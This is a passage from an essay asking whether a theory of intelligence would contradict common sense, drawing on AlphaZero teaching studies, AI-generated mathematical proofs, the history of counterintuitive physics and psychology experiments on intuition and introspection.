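People can test the limits view directly by studying machines that already outperform them. AlphaZero, a program from Google DeepMind, became far better at chess than any human by learning only from games against itself. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues tried to extract some of its chess knowledge and teach it to four grandmasters (*Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, 2023; published in *PNAS* in 2025). Three of the four had ratings above 2700, among the highest in the world.

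When AlphaZero considers a position, the activity inside its network forms a long list of numbers. The researchers looked for directions in this space of numbers that separated the lines of play AlphaZero preferred from those it rejected, and treated each direction as a possible concept. They kept only concepts that contained something missing from human games and that they could teach to another AI program. They then collected positions that illustrated each concept to use as puzzles.

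The grandmasters first solved a set of puzzles without help. They then saw the same puzzles with AlphaZero's move and the continuation it had calculated, but with no explanation in words. Finally they solved new puzzles based on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move. Schut and colleagues report percentages, which correspond to these numbers of puzzles:

| Grandmaster | Before seeing AlphaZero's play | After seeing it |
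|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 (0%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 2 | 4 of 12 (33%) | 7 of 12 (58%) |
| 3 | 3 of 12 (25%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 4 | 6 of 16 (38%) | 7 of 16 (44%) |

In one puzzle, a grandmaster made a natural developing move with a bishop. AlphaZero first moved the bishop to a different square, which provoked Black into pushing a pawn, and then retreated it to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The pawn's advance weakened the defences around Black's king, which allowed White to sacrifice the queen later. The grandmaster called AlphaZero's move clever. The grandmaster had solved none of the first four puzzles for this concept, and later solved two of the four new ones.

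The grandmasters didn't pick up another concept, which was to play for space and active pieces when behind in material. One found the right move in a practice puzzle but later rejected AlphaZero's move in a new one because Black could try to hold on to the extra material. Grandmasters also sometimes mentioned AlphaZero's move in their comments and then played something else. The researchers suspect that old habits were the cause. AlphaZero's ideas mostly combined familiar elements, such as space and king safety, but prioritized them differently.

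The study is small and had no comparison group that practised without seeing AlphaZero's play, so some of the improvement may have come from practice or from easier puzzles. A more important limitation is that the researchers had already discarded any concept they couldn't teach to another program, so the results don't show how much of AlphaZero's knowledge people could never learn. But after seeing a few examples, people seem able to learn at least some of what a superhuman player knows and human experts had missed.

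### Checking a proof and understanding it

In 1903 the mathematician Frank Nelson Cole showed that 2⁶⁷ − 1 is not prime by multiplying 193,707,721 by 761,838,257,287. Anyone can check the multiplication in an hour. They will then know for certain that the number isn't prime, but they won't know how Cole found the factors or why the number has those factors.

In 2026 AI systems began to produce vast proofs that leave mathematicians in a similar position. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he found with the company's AI model Claude. The hypothesis, which dates from 1859, implies that the number of primes up to any point stays very close to a simple estimate. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of an argument.

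*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026) appeared the next day. Experts had already vetted the formal statement of the hypothesis. Dozens of people compiled the code, and two independent tools confirmed that it proved exactly that statement. Several separate checking programs then accepted the proof, including two that have been proved unable to accept a false proof. None of this required anyone to follow the argument. *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) quotes the mathematician Kevin Buzzard as saying that "we don't even know why the theorem is true".

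The philosophers De Toffoli and Duede argue in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* that a real proof has to be intelligible and give people insight, so the AI's 17 million lines don't qualify. This is partly a dispute about the word "proof", because the Riemann hypothesis is true whatever anyone calls those lines. But the missing insight is still a loss, because people who lack understanding can't even work out what they need to know next, as the mathematician Henry Cohn argues in *The technical debt of AI-generated mathematics* (2026).

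Experts have already understood some proofs found by AI. In 2009 Scott Aaronson and Andris Ambainis made a conjecture about formulas that turn a string of bits into a number between 0 and 1. If the result varies noticeably between strings, and no term in the formula multiplies more than d bits together, then at least one bit should substantially influence the result. The conjecture implies that quantum computers have no enormous advantage on yes-or-no questions about random data.

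An AI system at the startup Physical Superintelligence proved the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture in 2026, showing that some bit has an influence of at least about 1/d⁶. Aaronson (2026), in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)*, gives two reasons to believe the proof: Lean had checked it, and human experts had gone through and understood it. Four computer scientists had also written an exposition of it. Aaronson himself did not yet understand the proof, and remarked that he was no longer an expert on his own conjecture.

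One obvious reason the Riemann proof is so much harder to absorb is its length. Landymore (2026), in *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that a written version runs to about 60,000 pages, which would take more than eight years to read at 20 pages a day. Alpöge suspects that most of it is unnecessary. The ideas are also at least partly familiar. In *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, Torres (2026) reports the number theorist Filippo Nuccio's view that the argument draws on most of the number theory of the past 50 years. The difficulty therefore seems to come more from the proof's length than from ideas humans are unable to grasp.

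Other proofs do seem alien at first. In October 2026 OpenAI released an AI-found proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a statement about how hard it is to find even approximate solutions to many problems. Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for much of her career, spent that evening trying to read it. In messages that her husband quotes in *The Mathocalypse* (2026), she called its central construction "some alien craziness" and said nobody could read the paper without help from AI. When she asked an AI model for two key claims, it assembled them from passages scattered through the paper. She also thought there might be another proof with a more natural construction.

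Mathematicians often find such proofs later, through a process that Tao (2026), in *Mathematics in the age of AI*, calls canonicalization. They restate a result in its natural generality, connect it to related results and give it "its right proof rather than its first proof". Tao regards this as the slowest stage of mathematics. Aaronson (2026), in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, expects it to take years in that case.

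A proof can also be extremely hard to find but easy to understand. Computer scientists spent about three decades on the sensitivity conjecture before Hao Huang proved it in 2019 with a short argument. In *Sensitivity Conjecture resolved*, Aaronson estimated that finding the proof had been hundreds of thousands or even millions of times harder than fully understanding it. The long failure to find general principles of intelligence is therefore only weak evidence that people couldn't understand them, even if AI systems find them first.

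People might also understand a principle without understanding why it is true. The Riemann hypothesis takes a few sentences to state, and mathematicians have assumed it in their arguments for decades without a proof. A law of learning could be just as short but have a derivation that nobody can follow. Engineers could still rely on it, much as astronomers relied on Newton's law of gravitation for two centuries without knowing how gravity crosses empty space.

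## What the history of science shows about intuition

Defenders of the revision view expect a theory of intelligence to contradict common sense, partly because successful theories in other subjects did. Newton's law of gravity appalled leading physicists of his day, and inertia, relativity, quantum mechanics and natural selection are other well-known examples. How much we can learn about intelligence from these cases depends on which belief was wrong in each, who held it, and why scientists gave it up.

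### Inertia

Under Newton's first law, an object keeps moving in a straight line at the same speed unless a force acts on it. If you push a book across a table and let go, it stops almost at once because of friction. Newton's law contradicts two earlier views. Aristotle thought that a moving object needs something to keep pushing it, unless it is returning to its natural place. Some medieval philosophers held instead that a thrower puts an "impetus" into a stone, which keeps it going until the impetus wears off.

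Philosophers held the mistaken belief as firmly as everyone else, and they gave it up partly because of astronomy. In 1543 Copernicus proposed that the Earth turns. Critics replied that a stone dropped from a tower should then land far to the west of it. At the equator, the ground would move at about 465 metres a second and carry the tower nearly a kilometre during a two-second fall. Galileo answered that the stone already shares the tower's motion and keeps it while falling. He also argued that a ball rolling down one slope will climb a second slope to almost its starting height. The gentler the second slope, the further the ball rolls to reach that height, so on a perfectly smooth and level surface it would never stop.

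Aristotle's mistake was a reasonable one. The physicist Carlo Rovelli argues in *Aristotle's Physics* (2013) that Aristotle's theory is a correct approximation to Newton's for objects moving through air or water, where people spend their lives. For example, a ball falling through air speeds up until the drag on it balances its weight. Drag on a ball grows roughly with the square of its speed, so the final speed is

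v = √(W ÷ c)

where W is the ball's weight and c depends on its size and on the air. If one ball weighs four times as much as another of the same size, it ends up falling twice as fast. The belief that heavy things fall faster is therefore true of long falls through air. It fails in a vacuum, as the astronaut David Scott showed in 1971 by dropping a hammer and a feather on the Moon.

### Relativity

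Before Einstein, everyone, including physicists, assumed that time passes at the same rate for everybody. They had no reason to doubt it until the late nineteenth century, when experimenters tried to detect the Earth's motion through the medium that supposedly carried light, and found nothing. In 1905 Einstein explained their failure with special relativity, which drops the assumption that everyone shares the same time. In his later theory of gravity, clocks also run faster where gravity is weaker.

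Both effects matter to anyone who uses satellite navigation. A GPS receiver works out its position from the arrival times of radio signals, so the clocks on the satellites have to agree very closely. The satellites travel at about 4 kilometres a second, which makes their clocks lose about 7 microseconds (millionths of a second) a day. They also orbit about 20,000 kilometres up, where weaker gravity makes the clocks gain about 45 microseconds a day. Overall, the clocks gain about 38 microseconds a day, according to an explanation from Ohio State University. Light travels more than 11 kilometres in that time, so uncorrected clocks would make the system useless within a day.

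In Physics Today in 2002, the physicist Neil Ashby recalled that before the first GPS satellite was launched in 1977, people were unsure of the size and even the sign of the relativistic correction its clock would need. The sign is hard to guess because a satellite's speed slows its clock while the weaker gravity speeds it up. The two effects cancel in an orbit about 3,000 kilometres above the ground, and clocks lose time in lower orbits and gain it in higher ones. The engineers built the satellite's clock so that they could correct it in either direction, then let it run uncorrected for three weeks. It gained 4.425 parts in ten billion, within 1% of the relativistic calculation. More than 60 years after Einstein completed general relativity, people could calculate and measure its effects but still couldn't safely rely on intuition to predict them.

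### Quantum mechanics

Quantum mechanics challenged the intuitions that objects have definite properties before anyone measures them and that a measurement in one place can't instantly affect something far away. Einstein held both beliefs, and in 1935 he and two colleagues argued that quantum mechanics must be incomplete. The disagreement seemed philosophical until 1964, when the physicist John Bell showed that the two beliefs together have testable consequences.

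In the usual version of the test, a source sends one photon, a particle of light, to each of two detectors. Each detector has two settings, which are angles of a polarizing filter, and gives a result of +1 or −1. Suppose every photon carries a definite answer for both settings, and the setting at one detector has no effect on the other. Call one photon's answers A₁ and A₂, and its partner's B₁ and B₂. Then for every pair,

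A₁B₁ − A₁B₂ + A₂B₁ + A₂B₂ = A₁(B₁ − B₂) + A₂(B₁ + B₂)

and the total must be 2 or −2. If B₁ and B₂ are equal, the first bracket is 0 and the second is 2 or −2. If they differ, the second bracket is 0 and the first is 2 or −2. Experimenters can use only one setting for each photon, but with many pairs they can estimate the average of each of the four products. Combining the averages in the same way gives a number called S, which can't be larger than 2.

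Quantum mechanics predicts that S can reach 2√2, or about 2.83. Each of the four terms contributes about 0.71 when the angles are 0° and 45° at one detector and 22.5° and 67.5° at the other, according to *Tackling Loopholes in Experimental Tests of Bell's Inequality* (2020). In *Approaching Tsirelson's bound in a photon pair experiment*, Poh, Joshi and colleagues (2015) measured 2.82759 ± 0.00051 from about 33 million photon pairs. Their detectors caught only about 40% of the photons that reached them, so they had to assume that these were a fair sample. Later that year, other groups ran experiments that did not need this assumption and still found violations of Bell's limit.

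These experiments show that the combination of beliefs is wrong, but physicists still disagree about which belief to give up. Some keep definite properties and accept that distant objects can influence each other. We can also imagine worlds that depart much further from common sense than quantum mechanics does, because even a value of S as high as 4 would not let anyone send messages faster than light. The physicist Nicole Yunger Halpern makes this point in *Humans can intuit quantum physics* (2019) and concludes that our quantum world looks tame by comparison.

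### Natural selection

Before Darwin, most naturalists thought that an organ as well suited to its purpose as the eye must have been designed. The clergyman William Paley made this argument famous in 1802, and Darwin admired it as a student. Most naturalists also thought that each species had a fixed nature. Darwin's theory contradicted both beliefs. Its denial that skilful work requires understanding was the "strange inversion" that outraged MacKenzie.

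Darwin's case rested on many facts, rather than a single experiment, that made little sense if each species had a separate origin. For example, the species on an island usually resemble those on the nearest mainland, even when their climates are quite different. Within about 20 years of *On the Origin of Species* (1859), most biologists accepted that living things share ancestors. Many still doubted that natural selection was the main cause of evolutionary change until the 1930s and 1940s, when biologists combined the theory with genetics.

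Natural selection also changes what counts as an explanation. In an example from the psychologist Andrew Shtulman, people readily explain that we have kidneys in order to filter blood, while a Darwinian explanation is that ancient animals with simple kidneys left more offspring than those without. Shtulman (2014) argues that learning how traits arise by natural selection involves reorganizing one's ideas, which he calls conceptual change, while learning about an unfamiliar animal's traits only adds to them.

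### Balls and curved tubes

Psychologists have tested whether people today still hold the old beliefs about motion. McCloskey, Caramazza and Green (1980), in *Curvilinear motion in the absence of external forces*, gave 47 students diagrams of balls moving along curved paths. Fifteen of the students had never studied physics, 22 had taken one high school course and ten had taken at least one college course. The students had to draw what each ball would do once nothing was forcing it to curve. The correct answer is always a straight line, but many students drew a curve. The Christian Science Monitor's *Naive physics* reported the results:

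| Problem | Students who drew a curved path |
|---|---|
| Ball leaving a C-shaped tube | 33% |
| Ball leaving a spiral tube | 51% |
| Ball released from a whirling string | 30% |

In interviews, some of the students explained that the tube or string gives the ball a curving "momentum" that gradually fades. This is close to the medieval theory of impetus, which they had presumably never studied. But on two of the three problems most of them didn't make this mistake, so the results don't show that people in general have a medieval theory of motion.

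The mistake also does not seem to be fixed from birth. In *Development of intuitive theories of motion*, Kaiser, McCloskey and Proffitt (1986) gave a curved-tube problem to children aged 4 to 12 and to college students. The youngest children did as well as the college students, while school-aged children did worse than either group.

People may not even have a theory of motion. Cooke and Breedin (1994), in *Constructing naive theories of motion on the fly*, note that the evidence for a general belief in impetus came largely from interviews with 13 people. In their own experiments, the answers depended on details that shouldn't matter to someone applying a consistent theory, such as whether people drew a path or chose one from a list. They concluded that people improvise an answer from whatever the problem brings to mind. They also cite an earlier finding that people make fewer mistakes when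 the spiral tube in the problem is a coiled garden hose with water running out of it, presumably because they have seen one.

In a later study, *The Motor System Does Not Use a Curvilinear Impetus Belief*, Jennings and Davies (2017) divided students into three groups. The first drew the path of a ball leaving a spiral tube, and 15 of its 24 members wrongly drew a curve. The second sat beside a real tube and chose from six printed paths, and did even worse. The third tried to catch a metal ball as it came out of the tube, and was the most accurate. However, the comparison is unreliable because the groups faced different standards. A catch counted as correct if the hand was within an inch of the ball's true path, whereas any curve on paper counted as a mistake.

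Smith, Battaglia and Vul, in *Different Physical Intuitions Exist Between Tasks, Not Domains*, ran a better test in which the same people did every task. People watched a ball swing from a cord on a computer screen. In one task, a knife cut the cord and they moved a bucket to catch the ball. In another, they chose when to cut the cord so that the ball would land in a fixed bucket. The ball's fall was hidden in both tasks, so they had to predict where it would land. Finally, they drew the ball's path on paper for four different moments of release.

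A model based on Newton's laws, with some allowance for uncertainty, fitted the catching and releasing of 24 of the 32 people better than any model based on a common misconception. But only seven people drew roughly correct paths, including just five of those 24. In a second experiment, a different group watched the pendulum swing before drawing, but still showed no sign of using more accurate principles.

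So "intuition" covers at least two abilities, which can disagree within one person. Newton's laws contradict the paths many people draw for moving objects but agree quite well with how they catch a ball. The same may be true of intelligence. People are good at predicting what their friends will do, which is more like catching a ball than drawing its path. A theory of intelligence could contradict nearly everything they say about how minds work and still agree with those predictions. Such a theory would partly support both Churchland, who argued that common-sense psychology is false, and Fodor, who defended it because it predicts behavior well.

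### Learning a theory that conflicts with intuition

Shtulman and his colleagues have studied what happens to an old intuition after someone learns the science that contradicts it. They ask people to judge statements as true or false as quickly as possible. "The moon revolves around the earth" agrees with intuition, while "the earth revolves around the sun" conflicts with it. The researchers tested 50 concepts from ten subjects, including astronomy, genetics and fractions. For 43 of them, people were slower or less accurate when the science conflicted with intuition, though most had taken several college courses in science and mathematics.

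Shtulman and Young (2024), in *Tempering the tension between science and intuition*, tried to remove the conflict between the two. In their first study, 100 students judged 480 statements about life and matter, some intuitive, such as "bricks have weight", and some counterintuitive, such as "bubbles have weight". Between statements, some students saw scientific pictures, such as a diagram of the forces on an object. Others saw everyday pictures, such as dumbbells, or no pictures. The scientific pictures made the students somewhat more accurate, with no clear difference between the two kinds of statement, but not faster. Correct answers to counterintuitive statements took about an eighth of a second longer than correct answers to intuitive ones.

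In the second study, 138 students judged statements before and after a seven-minute tutorial on either life or matter. The tutorial corrected common mistakes, for instance by pointing out that vapours are matter even though they are invisible. In the subject the students had just studied, accuracy on counterintuitive statements rose from 81% to 92%, and the gap in accuracy between the two kinds of statement shrank from 10 percentage points to 4. The delay also shrank slightly, but it did so just as much in the subject the tutorial hadn't covered, so the cause was probably practice with the task.

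Shtulman and Young infer that learning science adds a second understanding without erasing the first, and that both come to mind when someone reads the statement. The delay alone is weak evidence for this, since people might take longer over "bubbles have weight" because they seldom think about the weight of bubbles. But Shtulman also describes studies in which people with Alzheimer's disease, under no time pressure, judged that the sun is alive and that flowers are not, as young children do. Healthy people of a similar age rarely did so, which suggests that the patients' childhood ideas had persisted for decades after they learned otherwise.

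Professional scientists show the delay too. Biologists are slower to judge that plants are alive than that animals are, and physicists under time pressure tend to accept statements such as "moss forms around rocks to stop soil erosion". Shtulman and Young caution that many of these scientists were answering questions outside their own specialities. A string theorist, for example, may have no more practice thinking about moss than a non-scientist.

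These results suggest that Yudkowsky was half right in "Think Like Reality" about retraining intuition. People can acquire a new intuition, but they may not lose the old one. Yunger Halpern reports that physicists often guess the answer to a quantum problem by intuition before checking it with mathematics, and that some claim a better feel for quantum physics than for much of classical physics. Physicists with that skill could still hesitate briefly over a statement that conflicts with everyday experience.

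If the principles of intelligence are counterintuitive, people could probably still learn and use them. A delay of an eighth of a second makes no difference to a researcher who spends a month on a problem. It might matter more in snap judgements, such as deciding whether a fluent machine understands what it is talking about. However, the experiments tested ideas that the students had already met at school, and following a seven-minute reminder is much easier than learning a strange theory for the first time.

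### Whether the famous cases are typical

A list of surprising theories is not enough to show that common sense often fails in science, because people remember and retell discoveries partly for being surprising. Suppose ten of 100 theories conflict with common sense. If writers retell all ten but only nine of the other 90, more than half of the well-known theories will conflict with common sense. A reader who knew only those 19 would greatly overestimate how often common sense fails.

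Many discoveries fitted what scientists already believed. Uranus was straying from its predicted path, and in 1846 the astronomer Urbain Le Verrier calculated where an unknown planet would have to be to cause this. Observers in Berlin found Neptune within a degree of that position. Shtulman contrasts this with the discovery that the planets go round the Sun, which forced astronomers to change their ideas about what planets and stars are and why they move.

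Le Verrier then tried the same method on Mercury, whose orbit also differed slightly from the one Newton's theory predicted. In 1859 he proposed another unknown planet, which astronomers named Vulcan, and several people reported seeing it, but it doesn't exist. Newton's theory of gravity is not quite correct, and Einstein's theory accounts for the difference. The two puzzles looked alike, and an excellent astronomer sensibly proposed a new planet for both. But this time the explanation required a new theory of space and time, and nobody could have known that from how puzzling the orbit seemed. Similarly, researchers can't tell from how puzzling intelligence seems today whether its explanation will be strange.

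Neptune is a planet, not a general principle, so a defender of the revision view could fairly object to the comparison. But some very general principles also agree with common sense. One form of the second law of thermodynamics is that heat never passes by itself from a colder object to a hotter one. This applies to stars, engines and living cells, and it wouldn't surprise anyone who has let a cup of coffee go cold. Deeper versions of the law involve less familiar ideas, such as entropy, so the law is only partly intuitive.

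Many counterintuitive claims have also been wrong, so an idea's strangeness is not evidence that it is true. In 2011 physicists reported that particles called neutrinos had travelled from Switzerland to Italy slightly faster than light. The error was largely due to a loose cable. The photon experiment by Poh and colleagues tested a theory by the philosopher Alexei Grinbaum, which implied that quantum mechanics was only an approximation to something deeper. On certain assumptions, the theory implied that S could never exceed 2.82537, but the measured value was higher by more than four times its uncertainty. In both cases, scientists who trusted the established theory were right, although that theory had once seemed absurd too.

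To estimate how often correct theories conflict with common sense, a historian would have to choose theories without regard to how surprising they were, then find out what people had expected beforehand. Shtulman's 43 concepts out of 50 don't provide such an estimate, because he and his colleagues were studying subjects in which learners have to reorganize their ideas. He also writes that simply adding to one's knowledge is "far more common" than conceptual change, but he is describing learning, and the proportions might be quite different for discoveries. The historical cases show that a general theory can contradict almost everyone's expectations and be correct, but they don't show how likely a theory of intelligence is to do so.

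### Whether thinking is remote from experience

It might be more useful to ask where intuition fails. One popular answer is that it fails at scales far from daily life. Relativity fits this well. A clock in a car travelling at 100 kilometres an hour loses less than half a billionth of a second a day because of its speed, so no driver could have noticed. The photon experiments also fit, since nobody handles single photons in daily life.

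Natural selection works on a timescale remote from human experience. Suppose each member of a species copies itself, and one variety leaves 1% more offspring than the others. The ratio of that variety to the rest then grows by 1% every generation. For the variety to go from 1% of the population to 99%, the ratio has to rise from 1/99 to 99, a factor of 9,801, which takes about 920 generations. With one generation a year, no naturalist would live to see much of the change, but 920 years is almost nothing compared with the age of most rocks.

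Intuitions about inertia fail even for objects of ordinary size and speed, as when people draw the wrong path for a ball leaving a curved tube. Intuitions about probability also fail at ordinary scales. In a room of 23 people, it is more likely than not that two share a birthday, but most people don't believe this when they first hear it. They tend to think of the 22 people who might share their own birthday rather than all 253 possible pairs.

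Intuition seems to be most reliable where people have had plenty of practice and could see whether they were right. This explains why Aristotle's physics works in air and water, and why people can catch a ball whose path they can't draw. They know immediately when they miss a catch, but they rarely find out that they have drawn a trajectory wrong. On this account, an object's size matters less than whether people discover their mistakes about it in daily life.

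Thinking is very familiar, but people mostly practice using their minds and predicting what others will do, which gives them very little feedback about mechanisms. A person can recognize a friend's face thousands of times without learning anything about how the brain does it. The mechanism is also far from everyday experience, because it involves billions of cells exchanging signals that last about a thousandth of a second.

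Digestion shows that a mechanism can be hidden from experience and still work in a familiar way. Everybody eats, but physicians argued for centuries about whether the stomach grinds food, ferments it or dissolves it. In 1825 the army surgeon William Beaumont began lowering pieces of food on a silk thread into the stomach of Alexis St Martin, whose gunshot wound had never closed. Beaumont also put meat in a vial of St Martin's stomach juice, kept it warm and watched it dissolve. People had been unable to learn this from eating, but the answer was hardly shocking.

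Another reason learning in large neural networks is remote is that so many quantities change at once. If you peel a layer 5% of a cube's width from every face, the remaining cube is 90% as wide as the original, so the peel contains 1 − 0.9³, or about 27%, of the volume. In 100 dimensions, the same peel would contain 1 − 0.9¹⁰⁰, or more than 99.99%, of the volume. Networks have billions of parameters, so pictures based on three-dimensional hills and valleys may mislead even experts. Almost nobody would guess the result for 100 dimensions, which could support the revision view, but people can easily work it out using only repeated multiplication, which could support the continuity view.

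## How well intuitions about thinking have held up

People rarely find out whether they are right about how thinking works, so their intuitions about it could be badly wrong without causing them any trouble. Psychologists have tested some of these intuitions in experiments, and AI researchers have tested others by trying to build machines that think.

A failed prediction about minds supports the revision view only if people were wrong about what thinking consists of or where abilities come from. In 1958 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two founders of AI, predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. It took nearly 40. They were wrong about how long the work would take, but they could still have been right about how chess programs would work.

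### Reasons people give for their choices

Most people assume they know why they chose something. Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, describe a test in which 52 passers-by judged which of four pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. The pairs were identical. People chose the one on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left, but nobody gave its position as a reason. When the interviewer asked whether position could have affected their choice, almost everyone denied it.

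In another study, 81 students memorized pairs of words and later named the first example they could think of in various categories. Some of the pairs hinted at particular answers. Students who had learned "ocean-moon", for example, were more likely to name Tide when asked for a detergent. On average, the hints doubled the frequency of the expected answers, from 10% to 20%. The students remembered nearly all the pairs but almost never mentioned them as a reason for their answers. They said instead that Tide was the best-known brand, or that their mothers used it.

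People also reported influences that didn't exist. Students read an upsetting scene from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run*, but some read a version without a passage about a baby's messy crib. Leaving out the passage made no detectable difference to how moving they found the scene, but 86% of those who had read it said it made the scene more moving. Students who hadn't read the passage predicted much the same effect that its readers reported. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people explain their reactions using everyday theories about what usually causes what, rather than by observing the causes directly.

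They admitted that a student whose mother used Tide may have been right that this mattered more than the hint, and that some shoppers may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking silly. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) objects that the stocking study tested whether people knew what caused their decision, not whether they knew how they went about making it. A shopper might correctly remember feeling each pair in turn and settling on the last, without knowing that the order mattered.

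Nisbett and Wilson's own intuitions were no more accurate. They had picked situations in which they expected people to be wrong about what influenced them, but most of the factors they expected to matter had no effect, and many they expected to be irrelevant did matter.

### Choice blindness

The stocking study shows that position influenced shoppers as a group, but it doesn't show which shoppers were influenced. Johansson, Hall and colleagues found a way to detect false reasons given by individuals in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome* (2005). They showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women and asked which woman in each pair was more attractive. Three times per person, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the rejected photograph, then asked why the person had chosen it.

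People noticed the swap immediately in only 46 of 354 cases, or 13%. Counting everything they said afterwards raised the figure to at most 26%. Some people explained their choice by a feature that only the rejected woman had, such as dark hair when they had chosen a blonde. Others gave a reason that fitted only their original choice, so some memory of it had survived.

The researchers also measured how counterintuitive the result was. They described the swap to the people who had noticed nothing, as if it were a future experiment, and 84% of them said they would notice it.

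In *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm*, Taya, Gupta and colleagues (2014) repeated the experiment on a computer with 32 people in Singapore. They found a similar rate of immediate detection, 17%. But by the end, 75% of the participants had mentioned the swaps, either at the time or when asked whether they had noticed any problems. Some of those later reports may have been guesses.

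People may also notice a swap and say nothing. In *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025) tracked the pupils of most of their 64 participants, because pupils widen when people are surprised. The pupils widened after swaps whether or not the person reported one. Grassi and colleagues infer that people often detect the change but hesitate to mention it, perhaps because they assume they pressed the wrong key. Pupil widening doesn't prove this, since a brain might register a mismatch without the person being aware of it. Reluctance to speak up also can't explain every missed change, because Vogel, in a thesis at Lund University, found that people still miss false feedback when they have been told to look for it.

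Choice blindness is probably real but less common than the first experiment suggested. That experiment also involved choices that people had little reason to care about, such as between photographs of strangers. They might still notice a switch in something they cared about more, such as their dinner order.

### When experts distrusted introspection too much

Recent work suggests that many specialists have become too sceptical of introspection. Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, had people make 100 choices between two homes to rent. The homes differed in nine features, such as size, kitchen quality and traffic. In the textbook account of such choices, people give each home a score

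score = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + w₉a₉

where each a is the home's rating on one feature and each w is how much that feature matters to the person. The researchers estimated the weights from the choices people made, then compared them with the weights people said they had used. A correlation of 1 would mean that the two sets rose and fell together perfectly, and 0 would mean no relationship.

The average correlation was 0.80 in one study of homes, 0.86 in another, and 0.57 when people chose between films. Other participants saw all of one person's choices and were paid to work out that person's weights, but were less accurate than the person was. People therefore seem to know something about their own choices that they couldn't have learned just by watching themselves choose.

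In the studies of homes, common sense was closer to the truth than expert opinion. Before hearing the results, 147 decision scientists predicted how well people would do. Their average prediction was a correlation of 0.44, and the highest was 0.80, which only three of them gave. Senior faculty were the furthest off, with an average of 0.32.

Most people don't calculate the full score and instead take shortcuts, such as considering only the most important feature. Only 35 or 36% correctly reported which combination of shortcuts they had used, compared with 17% expected from guessing. The experts had predicted this accurately, at 36%.

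The conditions favoured introspection, because the researchers listed the features and told people in advance to pay attention to how they chose, whereas nobody told the shoppers to consider where the stockings were. Even so, people knew much more about which features mattered to them than about how they had combined them. This partly supports the revision view, because a theory of intelligence would have to explain the method, and most people described theirs incorrectly. (Language models can also give false accounts of how they do arithmetic.) But the correct descriptions, such as "you looked only at the price", would not be very surprising.

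### Moravec's paradox

Early AI researchers tended to assume that what people find difficult would also be difficult for machines. Playing chess and doing algebra seemed to need intelligence, while seeing a chair and walking around it did not. By 1961, a program by James Slagle could solve 84 of 86 calculus problems, most of them from university exams. But computers could not reliably tell cats from dogs in ordinary photographs until the 2010s.

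In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, the roboticist Hans Moravec wrote that it was fairly easy to make computers play draughts or do intelligence tests as well as adults, but difficult or impossible to give them a one-year-old's ability to perceive and move. This became known as Moravec's paradox. He attributed it to evolution, which has had hundreds of millions of years to improve animals' senses and movements but perhaps less than 100,000 to improve abstract thought. Like Cosmides and Tooby, he thought seeing feels easy because our brains are so good at it.

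By 2026 the paradox was only half true. Programs recognize objects and transcribe speech well, so much of perception is no longer a special obstacle, but movement still lags. AI systems achieved gold-medal-level scores on the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad problems, yet robots remain slower and less reliable at housework than most people. This may be partly because the internet contains trillions of words but very few records of how hard fingers press when they fold a shirt.

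The old intuition also held up quite well within mathematics. Computers mastered arithmetic first, then textbook calculus, then competition problems and finally research, roughly in order of how difficult people find them. The paradox gets attention because it compares the cases where people and machines differ most.

It was mainly a wrong forecast of difficulty, but the forecast relied on the wrong belief that the effort we feel shows how much work our brains are doing. That belief about minds is general enough to matter to the revision view, but its replacement isn't very strange. Anyone who can drive while holding a conversation knows that a complicated skill can come to feel effortless, so people can correct the mistake by extending an idea they already have.

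### The bitter lesson

Another common intuition among AI researchers was that the best way to make a machine think was to build in what people know about thinking. Sutton argues in "The Bitter Lesson" that this has failed repeatedly. In the 1970s, speech researchers wrote programs using knowledge of words, sounds and the human vocal tract, but statistical methods that did much more computation beat them. Computer vision programs used to look for edges and other hand-picked features, until neural networks that learned their own features overtook them. In chess and Go, programs based on search and learning beat those designed around human strategy.

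Sutton writes that in each case built-in knowledge helped at first and satisfied the researchers, but progress then levelled off. The breakthrough came from methods that kept improving as computers became cheaper. He calls the lesson bitter because researchers had wanted their own insights to matter.

Modern language models, which appeared around the time of his essay, have mostly confirmed his view. Linguists had spent decades writing grammars for computers, but networks trained to predict text now translate and converse far better than any program built on those grammars.

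The intuition was still partly right. Deep Blue examined about 200 million chess positions a second, but it judged them by some 8,000 features that its designers had built in with help from grandmasters. The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied to Sutton in 2019 that the networks behind the advances in vision also relied on a human insight, because their designers had arranged the connections so that a network trained to recognize a cat in one corner of a picture could recognize it in any other. Language models also use human knowledge, though they learn it from enormous amounts of human writing instead of being given it as rules.

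Sutton's lesson comes closer to supporting the revision view than Moravec's paradox does, because many experts were wrong about where ability comes from, not just about how soon it would arrive. But the winning ideas were old. In 1950, Alan Turing suggested building a machine like a child's mind and teaching it, instead of programming an adult mind. People were surprised by how far learning and search could go with enough computing power. The lesson also doesn't explain why these methods work so well.

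### Thinking without symbols

Many researchers also believed that thinking means applying rules to symbols, as a logician does when deriving one sentence from another. Newell and Simon proposed in 1976 that any system capable of general intelligence must work this way. Fodor held a similar view of human thought. The idea fits the everyday impression that we think in words.

Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for work on neural networks, had argued against this since the 1980s. He accepted that words go into a mind and come out of it, but saw no reason to think that the thinking in between is made of words or anything like them. It might instead be made of patterns of activity across many units, with similar things represented by similar patterns.

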